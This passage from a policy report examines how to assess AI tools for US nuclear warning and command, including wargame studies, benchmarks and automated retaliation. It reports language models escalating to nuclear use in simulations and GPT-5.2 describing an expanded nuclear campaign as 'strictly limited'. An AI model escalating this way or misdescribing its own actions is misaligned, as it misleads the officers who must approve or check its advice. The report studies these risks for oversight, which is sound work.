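A warning crew can reject a wrong output only if it still knows how to assess the evidence without the tool. Experts at a workshop feared that reliance on machines would erode people's skills and critical thinking, and that staff would panic if the AI failed. These concerns are not experimental results, so they do not establish how quickly skills would decline.

The concern is plausible in missile warning because crews can't practise on real attacks. They learn from exercises and from the routine events they assess every day. If a tool had settled 90% of the 1,544 routine conferences of 1979 without involving the crew, the crew would have had about 150 left to practise on. The tool would have saved a lot of work, but the centre would have needed more exercises to replace the lost practice.

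To measure the effect, the military could give the tool to some crews and not to others, and test both groups without it at the start and again after a year. Suppose both groups start with scores of 85%, and crews with the tool fall to 78% while the others fall to 84%. The tool would account for about six of the seven points lost. Without the comparison crews, a reviewer couldn't separate the tool's effect from that of staff turnover or a harder test.

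Sudden loss of the tool needs its own test, because staff may still have the skills to work without it but not be ready to use them. They might not know which alerts the tool had already dismissed, or might need several minutes to bring up the raw sensor displays. A crew that scores 85% in a planned exercise without the tool could score much lower in the five minutes after an unexpected failure, and five minutes could be most of the time available in a missile attack.

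### Advice from language models

The aircraft experiments tested one-line recommendations. A language model can also explain its recommendations, answer questions and argue, so it could influence people quite differently. There is little published evidence of how people use such models under the pressure of a military crisis.

A recent experiment shows that people can like a model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings they would give to a charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant who acted as an adviser, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the advisers. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

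The experiment couldn't show whether people would reject wrong advice, because a decision about donating has no correct answer. A lottery is also very different from a missile warning. Still, the results suggest that asking officers whether they trust a model is a poor substitute for measuring how they respond to its advice.

#### Consistency

If a model's advice changes when someone asks the same question again, an officer who sees only one answer can't know that the next would have been different. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models for such changes. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country making the decision and added sentences to some versions, then gave each model every prompt five times with the answer choices in random order.

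In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to use conventional or nuclear force, or to threaten it. All five answers agreed for 43% of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Part of this variation comes from a setting that adds some randomness to models' word choice. An engineer could reduce that randomness to get more repeatable answers, but the model might then repeat the same wrong answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, although in only 1.9% of its answers.

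The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's answers. Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and didn't change significantly for the other five models. This change could be appropriate, since a threat to a state's survival is relevant. Earlier research they summarise is more worrying, because it found that merely rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, could change a model's decision.

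A reviewer could have experts write ten versions of each question, agree that they all mean the same thing, and give each version to the tool ten times. If 60 of the 100 answers recommend waiting and 40 recommend raising the alert level, the tool shouldn't present either as its single recommendation. It could display the split, but a commander would still need to know why the answers differ.

#### Invented facts

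Language models produce unsupported statements that can look convincing. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of citations to articles that don't exist, sometimes attributed to a real author or journal.

Testers can count these errors by comparing each statement in a model's briefing with the reports it summarises. Suppose the reports don't support two of a briefing's 40 statements, an error rate of 5%. If officers with four minutes to read the briefing find one of the two, the other still reaches the commander. The test should record both the error rate and the share of errors that officers find, because a model with a higher error rate might be safer if its display helps readers find the errors.

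Some invented facts are more dangerous than others. A wrong date for an old exercise may not matter, but a false statement that an adversary has started fueling its missiles could. Testers should also count important facts that the briefing left out, which readers can't discover by checking the statements it contains.

In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that even advanced language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since, so his judgement is a reason to test a current model rather than proof that it would fail. The test would also have to cover the complete tool, because a model that can search classified reports and must quote its sources may make fewer errors than the same model answering from memory.

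### Language models in simulated crises

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five showed some initial escalation, with no predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

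Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that models "can be" more aggressive. Both 2024 studies used models that are now several generations old.

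Payne, of King's College London, ran his own simulation with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent accidents.

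The models used nuclear weapons often. Claude used at least tactical ones in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the content of the scenarios, because those with deadlines also differed in other ways. Even so, a test of a model for nuclear command should include deadlines, since a missile attack imposes one and a model that looks restrained without a deadline may escalate under one.

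The models' explanations could also mislead a reader. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An officer who read this explanation without looking closely at the action might have approved a far larger campaign than it implied. A drill could test for this by asking officers to state what the recommended action would do before they approve it.

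Payne's results look very different from those of Jensen and colleagues, whose models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers. Part of the gap comes from comparing a share of answers with a share of games. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 27% of games of average length, which is still far below Payne's 64% to 86%.

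The rest of the gap probably comes from the tasks and the models. Jensen and colleagues asked a single question about what a state should do. In Payne's games, a model faced an opponent that kept escalating, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. Neither figure measures how often AI in general recommends nuclear weapons.

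In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. The rate also varied with the country the model was advising, from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and a good adviser should take them into account.

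A model that always advised restraint would score perfectly on a measure of how little it escalates, but it could still give bad advice, such as recommending that the United States ignore a genuine attack on an ally. A reviewer therefore can't simply prefer the model that escalates least. To judge the advice, the reviewer would need to have experts answer the same questions and to record where the experts disagree. Jensen and colleagues had no such human comparison and recommend collecting one.

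### What a simulation can't show about real leaders

In these simulations, the model's choice either takes effect directly or is only recorded. A real president would hear from advisers and ask questions, and might ignore the model. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of cases could have no influence on a sceptical leader. Another model could strongly influence a leader without recommending anything, for instance by listing five military options and only one diplomatic one.

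To measure influence, researchers could give the same crisis to many teams of experienced officials. Each team would receive a briefing from human staff, a briefing from a model, or a briefing from the same model with deliberate errors added. The researchers would then compare the teams' decisions and count how many teams found the errors. Workshop participants also wanted more psychological research on how people react to different framings and sets of options, with and without AI analysis.

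Such an exercise would provide much better evidence than a contest between models, but it would also have limits. Officials may choose nuclear options more readily than they would in reality because they know nobody will die, or act more cautiously because colleagues are watching. Recruiting several hundred people with relevant experience would be difficult, and very few people have experience making decisions as president.

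The model in the exercise would also have to be the one the military intends to use. Jensen and colleagues point out that particular instructions, documents and tools can make a model behave differently from the basic version they tested.

### Whether AI could correct human bias

People already make serious mistakes in crises without AI, and some workshop participants thought AI could reduce bias and offer a more balanced analysis. Vaddi similarly argues that leaders in a nuclear war would have to track which targets were already destroyed while making decisions minute by minute, and that AI might do this faster and more accurately than people. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, would have done better to trust its machine.

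A language model adviser might help a president who was reluctant to abandon a failing military operation. Experiments on business decisions offer some support for this idea. People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In one study in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a language model advised on 2,000 investment scenarios. In 500 of them, earlier results had been bad and a vice-president at the company wanted to invest more in the same project, but the model never supported the plan.

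The other scenarios make this result less impressive. When earlier results had been good, the model's answers supported investing more in 5.6% of cases if the vice-president wanted to invest more, and in about 86% (calculated from the study's totals) if the vice-president proposed a more cautious plan. The model may have been producing arguments against whatever the vice-president proposed. That can be useful in an adviser, but it isn't the same as correcting a bias, and it would do harm whenever the leader was right.

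*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* says that models generate ideas "without human bias or emotion", but adds that acting without emotion may be a weakness in a crisis. The claim about bias and emotion is too strong for the models in these experiments. GPT-5.2 became more reckless when it faced defeat at a deadline, much as a desperate leader might, and some models in the benchmark leaned towards nuclear options when the prompt stressed a threat to survival.

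The drill can test whether a particular tool corrects human bias. If it does, staff will change their answer more often when their first judgement is wrong and the tool is right. The tool in the example seems to have done this, since it raised the number of right answers from 155 to 171 in the 180 cases where it was right. But the same staff lost seven right answers in the 20 cases where it was wrong. The tool prevented 16 mistakes and caused seven, so it would do more good than harm only if the mistakes it caused were, on average, less than about 2.3 times as serious as those it prevented. In missile warning, one mistake might waste an hour of the crew's time and another might persuade a president that an attack was under way, so the reviewer would have to look at each mistake individually.

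## Comparing AI with non-AI and doctrinal alternatives

An AI tool can prevent more harm than it causes and still be a poor choice, because a better radar or a change of plan might do more good. Supporters of AI in NC3 often promise more decision time, meaning the minutes leaders have to deliberate between a usable warning and the last moment when a given response is possible. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that leaders could gain this time in other ways, some riskier than AI and some less risky.

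### Where the minutes go

Suppose an adversary fires ICBMs at the US missile silos. An illustrative budget for the President's time might look like this:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Flight of the incoming missiles | 30 |
| Detecting the launch | −2 |
| Assessing whether it is an attack | −5 |
| Bringing the President and advisers together | −3 |
| Transmitting the order and launching | −5 |
| Left for the decision | 15 |

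If AI cut the assessment from five minutes to three, the President would have 17 minutes instead of 15, or 13% more. Even an instant assessment would add only five minutes. The gain could be smaller, because part of the assessment may consist of waiting for the missiles to rise into view of the ground radars, and software can't speed that up.

The deadline exists because the incoming warheads would destroy the ICBMs in their silos. To launch the missiles in time, the President has to give the order by about minute 25. Submarines at sea don't have to fire before the warheads land, and bombers can take off on warning and turn back.

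Published estimates vary. Hruby and Miller also estimated about 15 minutes for an ICBM attack. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) gave flight times of about 30 minutes for an ICBM and 15 for a submarine-launched missile, and thought a president might have six minutes at most to decide. Their 2024 sequel in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, quotes a figure of less than ten minutes. Hays expects 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks, but only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

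The choice of estimate greatly affects the case for AI. Two extra minutes are a modest addition to 15 minutes but increase six minutes by a third. If a submarine-launched missile took 15 minutes to arrive, the procedures in the table would take all 15, and the President would have only the two minutes that AI saved. In practice, officers would probably carry out some steps at the same time.

### Whether faster analysis means longer deliberation

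In a debate with Paul Scharre on this subject, former Pentagon official and congressional staffer Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision, according to Breaking Defense. Hays adds that clearer warning data could let more people join the discussion and give them longer to talk.

By contrast, the workshop participants worried that AI would hurry leaders, because a faster tempo would leave less time for deliberation. This could happen in at least two ways. Leaders might feel ready to decide as soon as they see an assessment that looks complete. Military planners might also come to rely on the minutes AI saves and make the whole schedule earlier, so that staff expect the President's answer at minute 20 instead of minute 25.

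Neither effect changes a missile's flight time, so once an attack is under way, AI would shorten deliberation only if people chose to decide earlier than they had to. A rule could discourage this. For example, staff might agree not to ask for a decision before a certain minute. There is a precedent for deliberate delay in the electronic locks on US nuclear weapons, which, according to Hays, designers built to slow the process and allow for final human oversight.

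Tempo is a more serious concern in the days before an attack. Suppose analysts now take six hours to report that an adversary's missile launchers have left their bases, and AI reduces this to ten minutes. The United States might raise its alert level before the adversary had time to explain that the movement was an exercise. The adversary would then have to respond to the alert, perhaps with fast tools of its own. There is little published evidence on how large either effect would be.

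### Stating the need without naming a technology

How officials word a need can determine which solutions they consider. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued a request called *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with proposals due by 24 September 2026. The unit said that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to track emerging threats. That problem has several possible solutions, but the unit asked for "AI-based software tools", so a company could not have met the request by offering only a sharper radar.

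The unit wants the display to show new data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. This is a sensible software requirement, but a three-second difference would hardly affect a 15-minute decision. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that bidders should show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. That comparison could show that a product improves on what the military has now, but not that it is better than the other things the military could do.

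A neutral statement of the need might be that the President can respond to a real attack and does not respond to a false one. Officials could then add measurable conditions, such as a minimum decision time and limits on false alarms and missed attacks. They should be careful about making time itself the goal, because a need stated as "two more minutes before the silos are hit" excludes any plan that would let the United States wait to respond until after they are hit.

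Five options could meet the broader need, and they need not exclude each other.

### AI sensor fusion

The main argument for using AI to merge sensor data is that it could give leaders a clearer picture sooner. Depp and Scharre, who are wary of automation elsewhere in nuclear operations, think AI could improve stability by reducing the risk of a surprise attack. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles, and look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

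Agahi also explains that the main limit of such tools is that even if AI correctly detects a launch, people need to understand the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. In the debate with Mineiro, Scharre's main objection was the lack of training data for a nuclear war, but Scharre also said that nuclear command and control needs "zero tolerance for failures".

Every option can fail, with or without AI. The present warning system produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980 without machine learning, and a new radar would have faults too. The lack of training data is a good reason to expect AI to fail in different and perhaps worse ways, but a reviewer would still have to compare those failures with those of the alternatives.

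### Better sensors and communications without AI

Better communications equipment could save the same two minutes at other stages. If a more reliable secure link cut the time needed to convene the President and advisers from three minutes to two, and better radio equipment cut transmission and launch from five minutes to four, the President would have 17 minutes without any change to the assessment.

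Hays's first recommendation for modernisation is to put "resilience and redundancy over raw speed". He wants a system that keeps working when some of its parts fail, and warns that automated speed could bypass the sensors needed to confirm an attack. Adding sensors of a different physical type would help with this. Engineers can also measure a radar's range or a link's capacity much more directly than they can predict how a learned model would behave in a war.

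China seems to be taking a similar approach. Su and colleagues describe a growing Chinese network of early-warning satellites and radars, some of which can detect stealth aircraft or targets over the horizon. They note that AI has not yet been directly associated with this work.

New satellites and radars are expensive, take years to build, and may then stay in service for decades. They also produce more data, which Agahi warns analysts may struggle to process quickly enough in a crisis. Some of the benefit of new sensors may therefore depend on better software, though rule-based software might be good enough.

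### Briefings, staffing and drills

In their 2024 article in War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin make a strong case for having presidents take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, a change that needs no AI. They say that presidents don't currently take part, so a president would face an attack without ever having practised for it. They call this "on-the-job training at its worst".

One proposal is for each new president to meet with advisers in peacetime, work through several possible attacks and choose a preferred response to each. These choices would then go into an automated system, but the meeting would be useful without one. If preparation cut the time a president needs to have unfamiliar options explained from four of the 15 minutes to one, it would save three minutes, which is more than the AI tool adds in the example.

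Other training could save time later in the process. Nuño and Standley, as summarised in a War on the Rocks article, propose better training for nuclear operators in responding promptly to surprise launch orders. Staffing might also help if, for example, a warning centre assigned one officer to look only for evidence that an alarm is false.

Nobody can make a president attend, and one who does may forget the details or follow an earlier choice too readily when the real attack differs from the scenario. Faster launch crews would not prevent a launch based on a false warning. But these options cost little, and the military can easily abandon them if they don't work.

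### Ending reliance on launch under attack

Under this option, the United States would no longer plan to launch its ICBMs before incoming warheads landed, so the President would no longer have to decide by minute 25. The decision could wait until it was clear whether an attack had happened, provided that a lawful decision-maker, enough weapons and some means of communication survived.

US officials usually use "launch under attack" to mean launching missiles after several independent sensors have confirmed an attack but before any warhead explodes. Su and colleagues find this term misleading and note that others call the same policy "launch on warning". Hays uses "launch under attack" to mean waiting to launch until the first nuclear explosions. A reviewer who confused the two meanings would badly misjudge the danger of false alarms, because a false alarm, which produces no explosion, could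 trigger a launch under the first meaning but not the second.

Hays writes that US plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and waiting until the attack is over. The government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would choose.

#### The case against the policy

Kemp and Montoya (2023), in *Launch Under Attack*, likened the policy to a sword of Damocles, a constant danger. Leaders who wait will learn that an alarm was false when no warheads arrive, but they cannot recall missiles they have already launched. Launching would also not stop the warheads already on their way to the United States, though it might destroy some that the adversary had not yet fired.

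Depp and Scharre recommend a stronger second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, as a safer response to new threats than automated launch. Such a force would also make waiting less risky.

#### The case for keeping it

Lowther and Williams replied to Kemp and Montoya in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (War on the Rocks). They want to keep the ICBMs on alert with the option of launching under attack, so that the force survives a conflict and adversaries don't seriously consider a first strike. Their reasoning is that an adversary gains little by attacking silos if the missiles may be gone when the warheads arrive.

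According to War on the Rocks, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review kept part of the force on daily alert, with the option of prompt launch, partly to "maximize decision time". This reasoning is correct as long as there is a deadline for launching. If the deadline is 30 minutes, a missile that can launch in five minutes lets the President wait until minute 25, whereas one that needs 15 minutes forces a decision by minute 15.

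In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin wrote that if the US waited out a first strike before responding, many Americans could die, the national leadership might be killed, and the surviving arsenal and command system would be weaker. They also thought this approach would require radically changing the modernisation plan, including moving some ICBMs to road or rail launchers. The existing plan was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

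The first of these drawbacks isn't a strong argument for launching early, since most of those people would die whether or not the President launched before impact. It matters only if the threat of an early launch prevents the attack. The possible loss of leaders and communications is a stronger objection, and the United States would have to better protect both before it could rely on waiting.

#### What the disagreement depends on

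The case for launching ICBMs early depends heavily on the submarines. If they can survive and receive orders, an adversary that destroyed every silo would still face devastating retaliation, so launching early would add little. But Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that warns that AI, quantum computing and new sensors could make submarines easier to find. The report recommends road-mobile ICBMs as a supplement. If submarines became vulnerable, the argument for launching silo missiles early would be stronger, although mobile missiles might solve the same problem.

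The President could "end reliance" by changing the plans but leaving the missiles on alert, by taking the missiles off alert, or by retiring them. Changing only the plans would cost little and be easy to reverse. It would also preserve some deterrence, because an adversary couldn't be sure that the United States would wait. For the same reason, it would do little to reassure an adversary that fears an accidental launch.

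### Automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons may leave too little time for a president to decide anything. They compared automation with three alternatives in 2019:

- building forces that could absorb a first strike, with the costs described above;
- improving intelligence on an adversary's preparations and striking first, which they considered contrary to American values but possibly preferable to destruction;
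- placing missiles near an adversary's territory so that it has equally little time, in the hope of forcing it to negotiate.

They acknowledged that the last of these could start a race for first-strike weapons if a country such as China refused to negotiate. It would also endanger the United States by leaving the adversary less time to recognise its own false alarms. Striking first would require the President to act on intelligence about an attack that might never come. Neither approach would give leaders more time to check a warning.

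Their fourth option was an AI system that carries out decisions the President has already made. The 2024 version would work as follows:

1. The President chooses responses to a range of attack scenarios in peacetime.
2. In manual mode, the system processes warning data and shows the President the earlier choice that best fits the attack.
3. In automatic mode, the system detects incoming weapons, finds the closest scenario and authorises the response itself.
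4. During a crisis, the President could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the President, not the AI, would still make the decision, but earlier. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system forwarded an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin expect the threat of assured retaliation to encourage restraint. They also said in 2019 that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country chose.

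Within a month, O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an American "dead hand" should remain "a dead issue". Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out such systems explicitly, because an accident could easily lead to nuclear war.

Perimeter, the Soviet system that inspired the idea, may instead have let leaders take longer to decide, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. According to Depp and Scharre, if the system detects signs of a nuclear attack and then receives no signal from senior commanders, it reportedly passes launch authority to a junior officer. Lowther and McGiffin don't mention the officer. They say Perimeter launches command missiles that send authorisation codes to the nuclear forces.

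In automatic mode, the American system would respond to incoming weapons without waiting until contact with leaders was lost. The President could spend hours in peacetime considering hypothetical attacks but would have no time to consider the real one. Agreement between algorithms would be a weak safeguard if they all received the same false data. In November 1979, screens displayed a simulated Soviet attack. If such a system had been in automatic mode and had relied on those screens, every algorithm might have classified the attack as real.

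The President would also switch to automatic mode in a crisis, when unusual military activity makes false alarms more likely. The system's main advantage is that it could retaliate after an attack had killed the leadership. Better communications and a reliable line of succession could provide much of the same assurance of retaliation while leaving the decision to a person.

### How adversaries might react

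A change that makes the US system safer can still increase the danger of nuclear war if it frightens another country into a riskier policy. To use invented numbers, suppose a new tool halves the annual probability of an accidental US launch from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. If China responded by preparing to launch on warning, and this created a new risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, the combined risk would be 2.5 times what it was before. An assessment that covered only the US system would count the reduction but leave out the larger increase.

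#### Fear for second-strike forces

AI that finds mobile missiles or submarines could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Su and colleagues cite Tsinghua University research finding that China and Russia increasingly worry about US technology for tracking mobile launchers. A UK House of Lords committee concluded in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

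According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, US companies already sell AI for predicting military activity. One of them, Rhombus Power, reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. Little can be inferred from that rate about how well the software would find a hidden missile, since some events are much easier to predict than others. The company also claims it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. Better surveillance might prevent such a misunderstanding, but the company's claim is not independent evidence that it did.

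A threatened country could build more missiles, hide them better or prepare to launch them sooner. The US government has said that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and cites China's new missile silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Neither statement shows that US AI caused the change. China has also long had reason to worry about US missile defence and accurate conventional weapons.

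The five options differ in how much they would add to this fear. Software that only tracks missiles after launch would give an adversary little reason to worry about its hidden forces. But the Defense Innovation Unit wants its new tool to combine satellite images, live video and secret intelligence, and to find "predictive threat behaviors". A Chinese planner could reasonably suspect that such a tool would also search for missiles before launch. New satellites without AI could cause the same suspicion, while drills for the President would cause very little.

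#### Worst-case beliefs about automation

Adversaries can't inspect the software in a US command centre. Workshop participants feared states would assume the worst about each other, including that an opponent had linked its early-warning system to automatic launch. They also thought China and the United States each already assumed the other was combining AI with nuclear weapons to its disadvantage.

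Lowther and McGiffin would see part of this effect as a benefit, because they want an adversary to believe that US retaliation is automatic. That belief could well discourage a deliberate attack, but it would be less helpful if the adversary feared a US mistake. Suppose China believed that a US computer could launch missiles in response to a false alarm, and then saw signs of a fault in US satellites. Chinese leaders might put their forces on higher alert, or even consider attacking first, because they couldn't expect a US official to stop the launch.

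A promise of human control could reduce this fear, but only as far as adversaries believe it. The wording of public documents can affect the fear too. In one request, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for alerts that can support "automated workflows" as well as human analysts. The request covers space and missile threats generally and doesn't propose automatic nuclear launch, but an adversary that already expects the worst might not make that distinction.

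#### Whether China's choices should change the US analysis

The workshop's main question about China was whether anything China did with AI should significantly influence the US analysis. The published findings include no answer. Participants had little public information about China's plans, but they suggested that the Chinese military favours "intelligent" warfare with a more centralised command, and that President Xi Jinping might take a different view.

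Chinese AI should affect the US analysis if it changes the threat. If it helped China find US submarines, for instance, waiting out an attack would become riskier. If it made deceptive signals easier to produce, a US fusion tool would have to pass harder tests. The analysis should also include likely Chinese reactions to a US decision.

China's use of AI for a task is not, by itself, a reason for the United States to do the same. A US warning tool doesn't become more accurate because China has one. A faster Chinese decision to attack might reduce the warning that US intelligence could give before launch, but it wouldn't shorten the missile's flight. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind could push states into deeper automation. A reviewer can guard against this by asking which row of the US assessment China's action would change, and by how much.

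If the United States and China negotiated limits on automation, the United States could gain something in return for not using a tool. That would be a reason for officials to discuss the tool with China before deploying it, but not to rate its performance more highly.

### The Pentagon's analysis of alternatives

Before the Department of Defense buys a major system, it normally compares the options in a study called an analysis of alternatives. The military service that wants the system leads the study, and for the largest programmes the Pentagon's cost-assessment office sets guidelines and reviews the work. Analysts define the gap in capability, list possible solutions (including keeping the present equipment), and estimate the effectiveness, lifetime cost and risk of each. They then check whether changing their assumptions changes the ranking of the options.

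The department has been changing its buying procedures to speed them up, and some of the faster routes don't require a full analysis. For example, prototypes like those the Defense Innovation Unit buys can often go ahead without one.

Even a thorough study rarely considers ending reliance on launch under attack, because it usually begins after officials have decided that they need new equipment. An earlier stage is supposed to consider changes in training, organisation and doctrine, but the people who carry it out still take the President's nuclear guidance as given.

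Suppose the Space Force studies how to speed up warning assessments. Its analysts assume that STRATCOM needs an answer within five minutes, because current plans include the option of launching before impact. They compare AI, a better radar and extra staff, and recommend the cheapest way to meet the deadline. They can't recommend that the President drop the option that created the deadline, because the Space Force has no authority over it. Even an excellent study could therefore miss the cheapest way to reduce the need for speed.

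The department could correct for this by running the same study twice, once under the present launch policy and once assuming the President changes it. If an expensive AI tool is worth buying only under the present policy, the President's advisers should know that before the department signs the contract.

### The options side by side

The entries in this table are judgements based on the arguments above, and most are uncertain.

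| Criterion | AI sensor fusion | Better sensors and links | Briefings, staffing and drills | Ending reliance on launch under attack | Automated retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | About 2 minutes in the example | Up to a few minutes | Perhaps a few minutes; unmeasured | Removes the deadline for silo missiles | None during an attack |
| Risk of launch after a false alarm | Could fall or rise | Falls if the sensors are independent | Probably falls if staff practise rejecting false alarms | Falls the most | Rises the most |
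| Ability to respond to a real attack | Better if it misses fewer attacks | Better | Slightly better | Silo missiles may be lost; submarines and bombers remain | Better if leaders are dead |
| Resistance to attack | Open to deceptive inputs and corrupted data | More backup routes, but more equipment to attack | Little new to attack | Depends less on sensors and more on surviving command posts | Deception could cause a launch |
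| Adversary reaction | Mild, unless it can find hidden missiles | Mild, unless it can find hidden missiles | Very little | Reassuring if believed; critics fear a weaker deterrent | May deter an attack, but may also cause fear and imitation |
| Reversibility | Easy until crews lose their skills | Hard, because equipment lasts for decades | Easy | Easy if the missiles stay on alert | Easy to switch off, but a launch is final |
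| Cost | Uncertain | High | Low | Low for an order; high with mobile missiles | Uncertain, probably high |
| Quality of evidence | Fair on false alarms, poor on attacks | Good on equipment, poor on war | Good for crews, poor for presidents | Poor on deterrence | Very poor |

A reviewer can first remove any option that is worse than another on at least one criterion and better on none. Suppose two contractors each offer fusion software that saves two minutes. If one product costs more, raises more false alarms and has no advantages, the reviewer can reject it without deciding how much each criterion matters.

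This test removes none of the five broad options. Automated retaliation does badly on most criteria but has a possible advantage if an attack kills the leadership. To eliminate it, a reviewer must show that another option provides equally reliable retaliation, or apply a minimum standard that no advantage can outweigh. Section 1638's requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential decision is one such standard, and the automatic mode would probably fail it.

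The ranking of the remaining four options depends on priorities. In the next example, each option has invented scores out of 10 on three combined criteria, where higher is better.

| Option | Avoiding a mistaken launch | Responding to a real attack | Low cost and easy reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sensor fusion | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Better sensors and links | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Briefings, staffing and drills | 5 | 6 | 9 |
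| Ending reliance on launch under attack | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The reviewer multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, for example, AI fusion gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4. Four sets of weights, in the same order as the criteria, give four different winners:

| Option | 60/20/20 | 20/60/20 | 20/50/30 | 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
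| AI sensor fusion | 6.4 | 6.8 | **6.8** | 6.8 |
| Better sensors and links | 6.0 | **7.2** | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Briefings, staffing and drills | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 | **7.0** |
| Ending reliance on launch under attack | **7.6** | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

An official who favored AI could choose the third set of weights, under which AI leads by 0.1. Reviewers should therefore agree on the weights before they see the scores, and publish how much the weights would have to change to alter the result. They should also avoid counting the same benefit twice. Extra decision time has no separate column here because it is valuable mainly for helping leaders avoid a mistaken launch or respond properly to a real attack.

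Adding up separate scores also hides how the options affect each other. The two more minutes AI gives the President are worth much less under a policy that no longer requires a decision before the silos are hit. A new communication link may be worth more under that policy, because the United States would need the link to work after an attack. Reviewers should score likely combinations as well as single options.

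Better evidence can sometimes matter more than agreement on weights. The score of 4 for ending reliance on launch under attack reflects doubts about whether enough forces and communications would survive. If a study of submarines and their radio links justified raising that score to 8, the option would rank first under all four sets of weights.

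## Who would run the review, and on what evidence

Someone has to agree on those weights, run the tests and turn down proposals that fail. The most detailed public plan is a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. It proposes a standard guidance document for assessing AI in both NC3 and the upkeep of the warhead stockpile. Five bodies would write it:

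- the Assistant Secretary of Defense's office for nuclear deterrence, which oversees modernisation;
- STRATCOM, which knows the operational needs and the risks of escalation;
- DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which has experience in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses;
- the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which would keep the document in line with wider policy and international commitments;
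- the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the stockpile and nuclear safety.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework with STRATCOM. The AI office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, either as full members or on a subcommittee. This would bring together nuclear and AI expertise, since no single office now has both.

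### The wrong council, or at least not the nearest one

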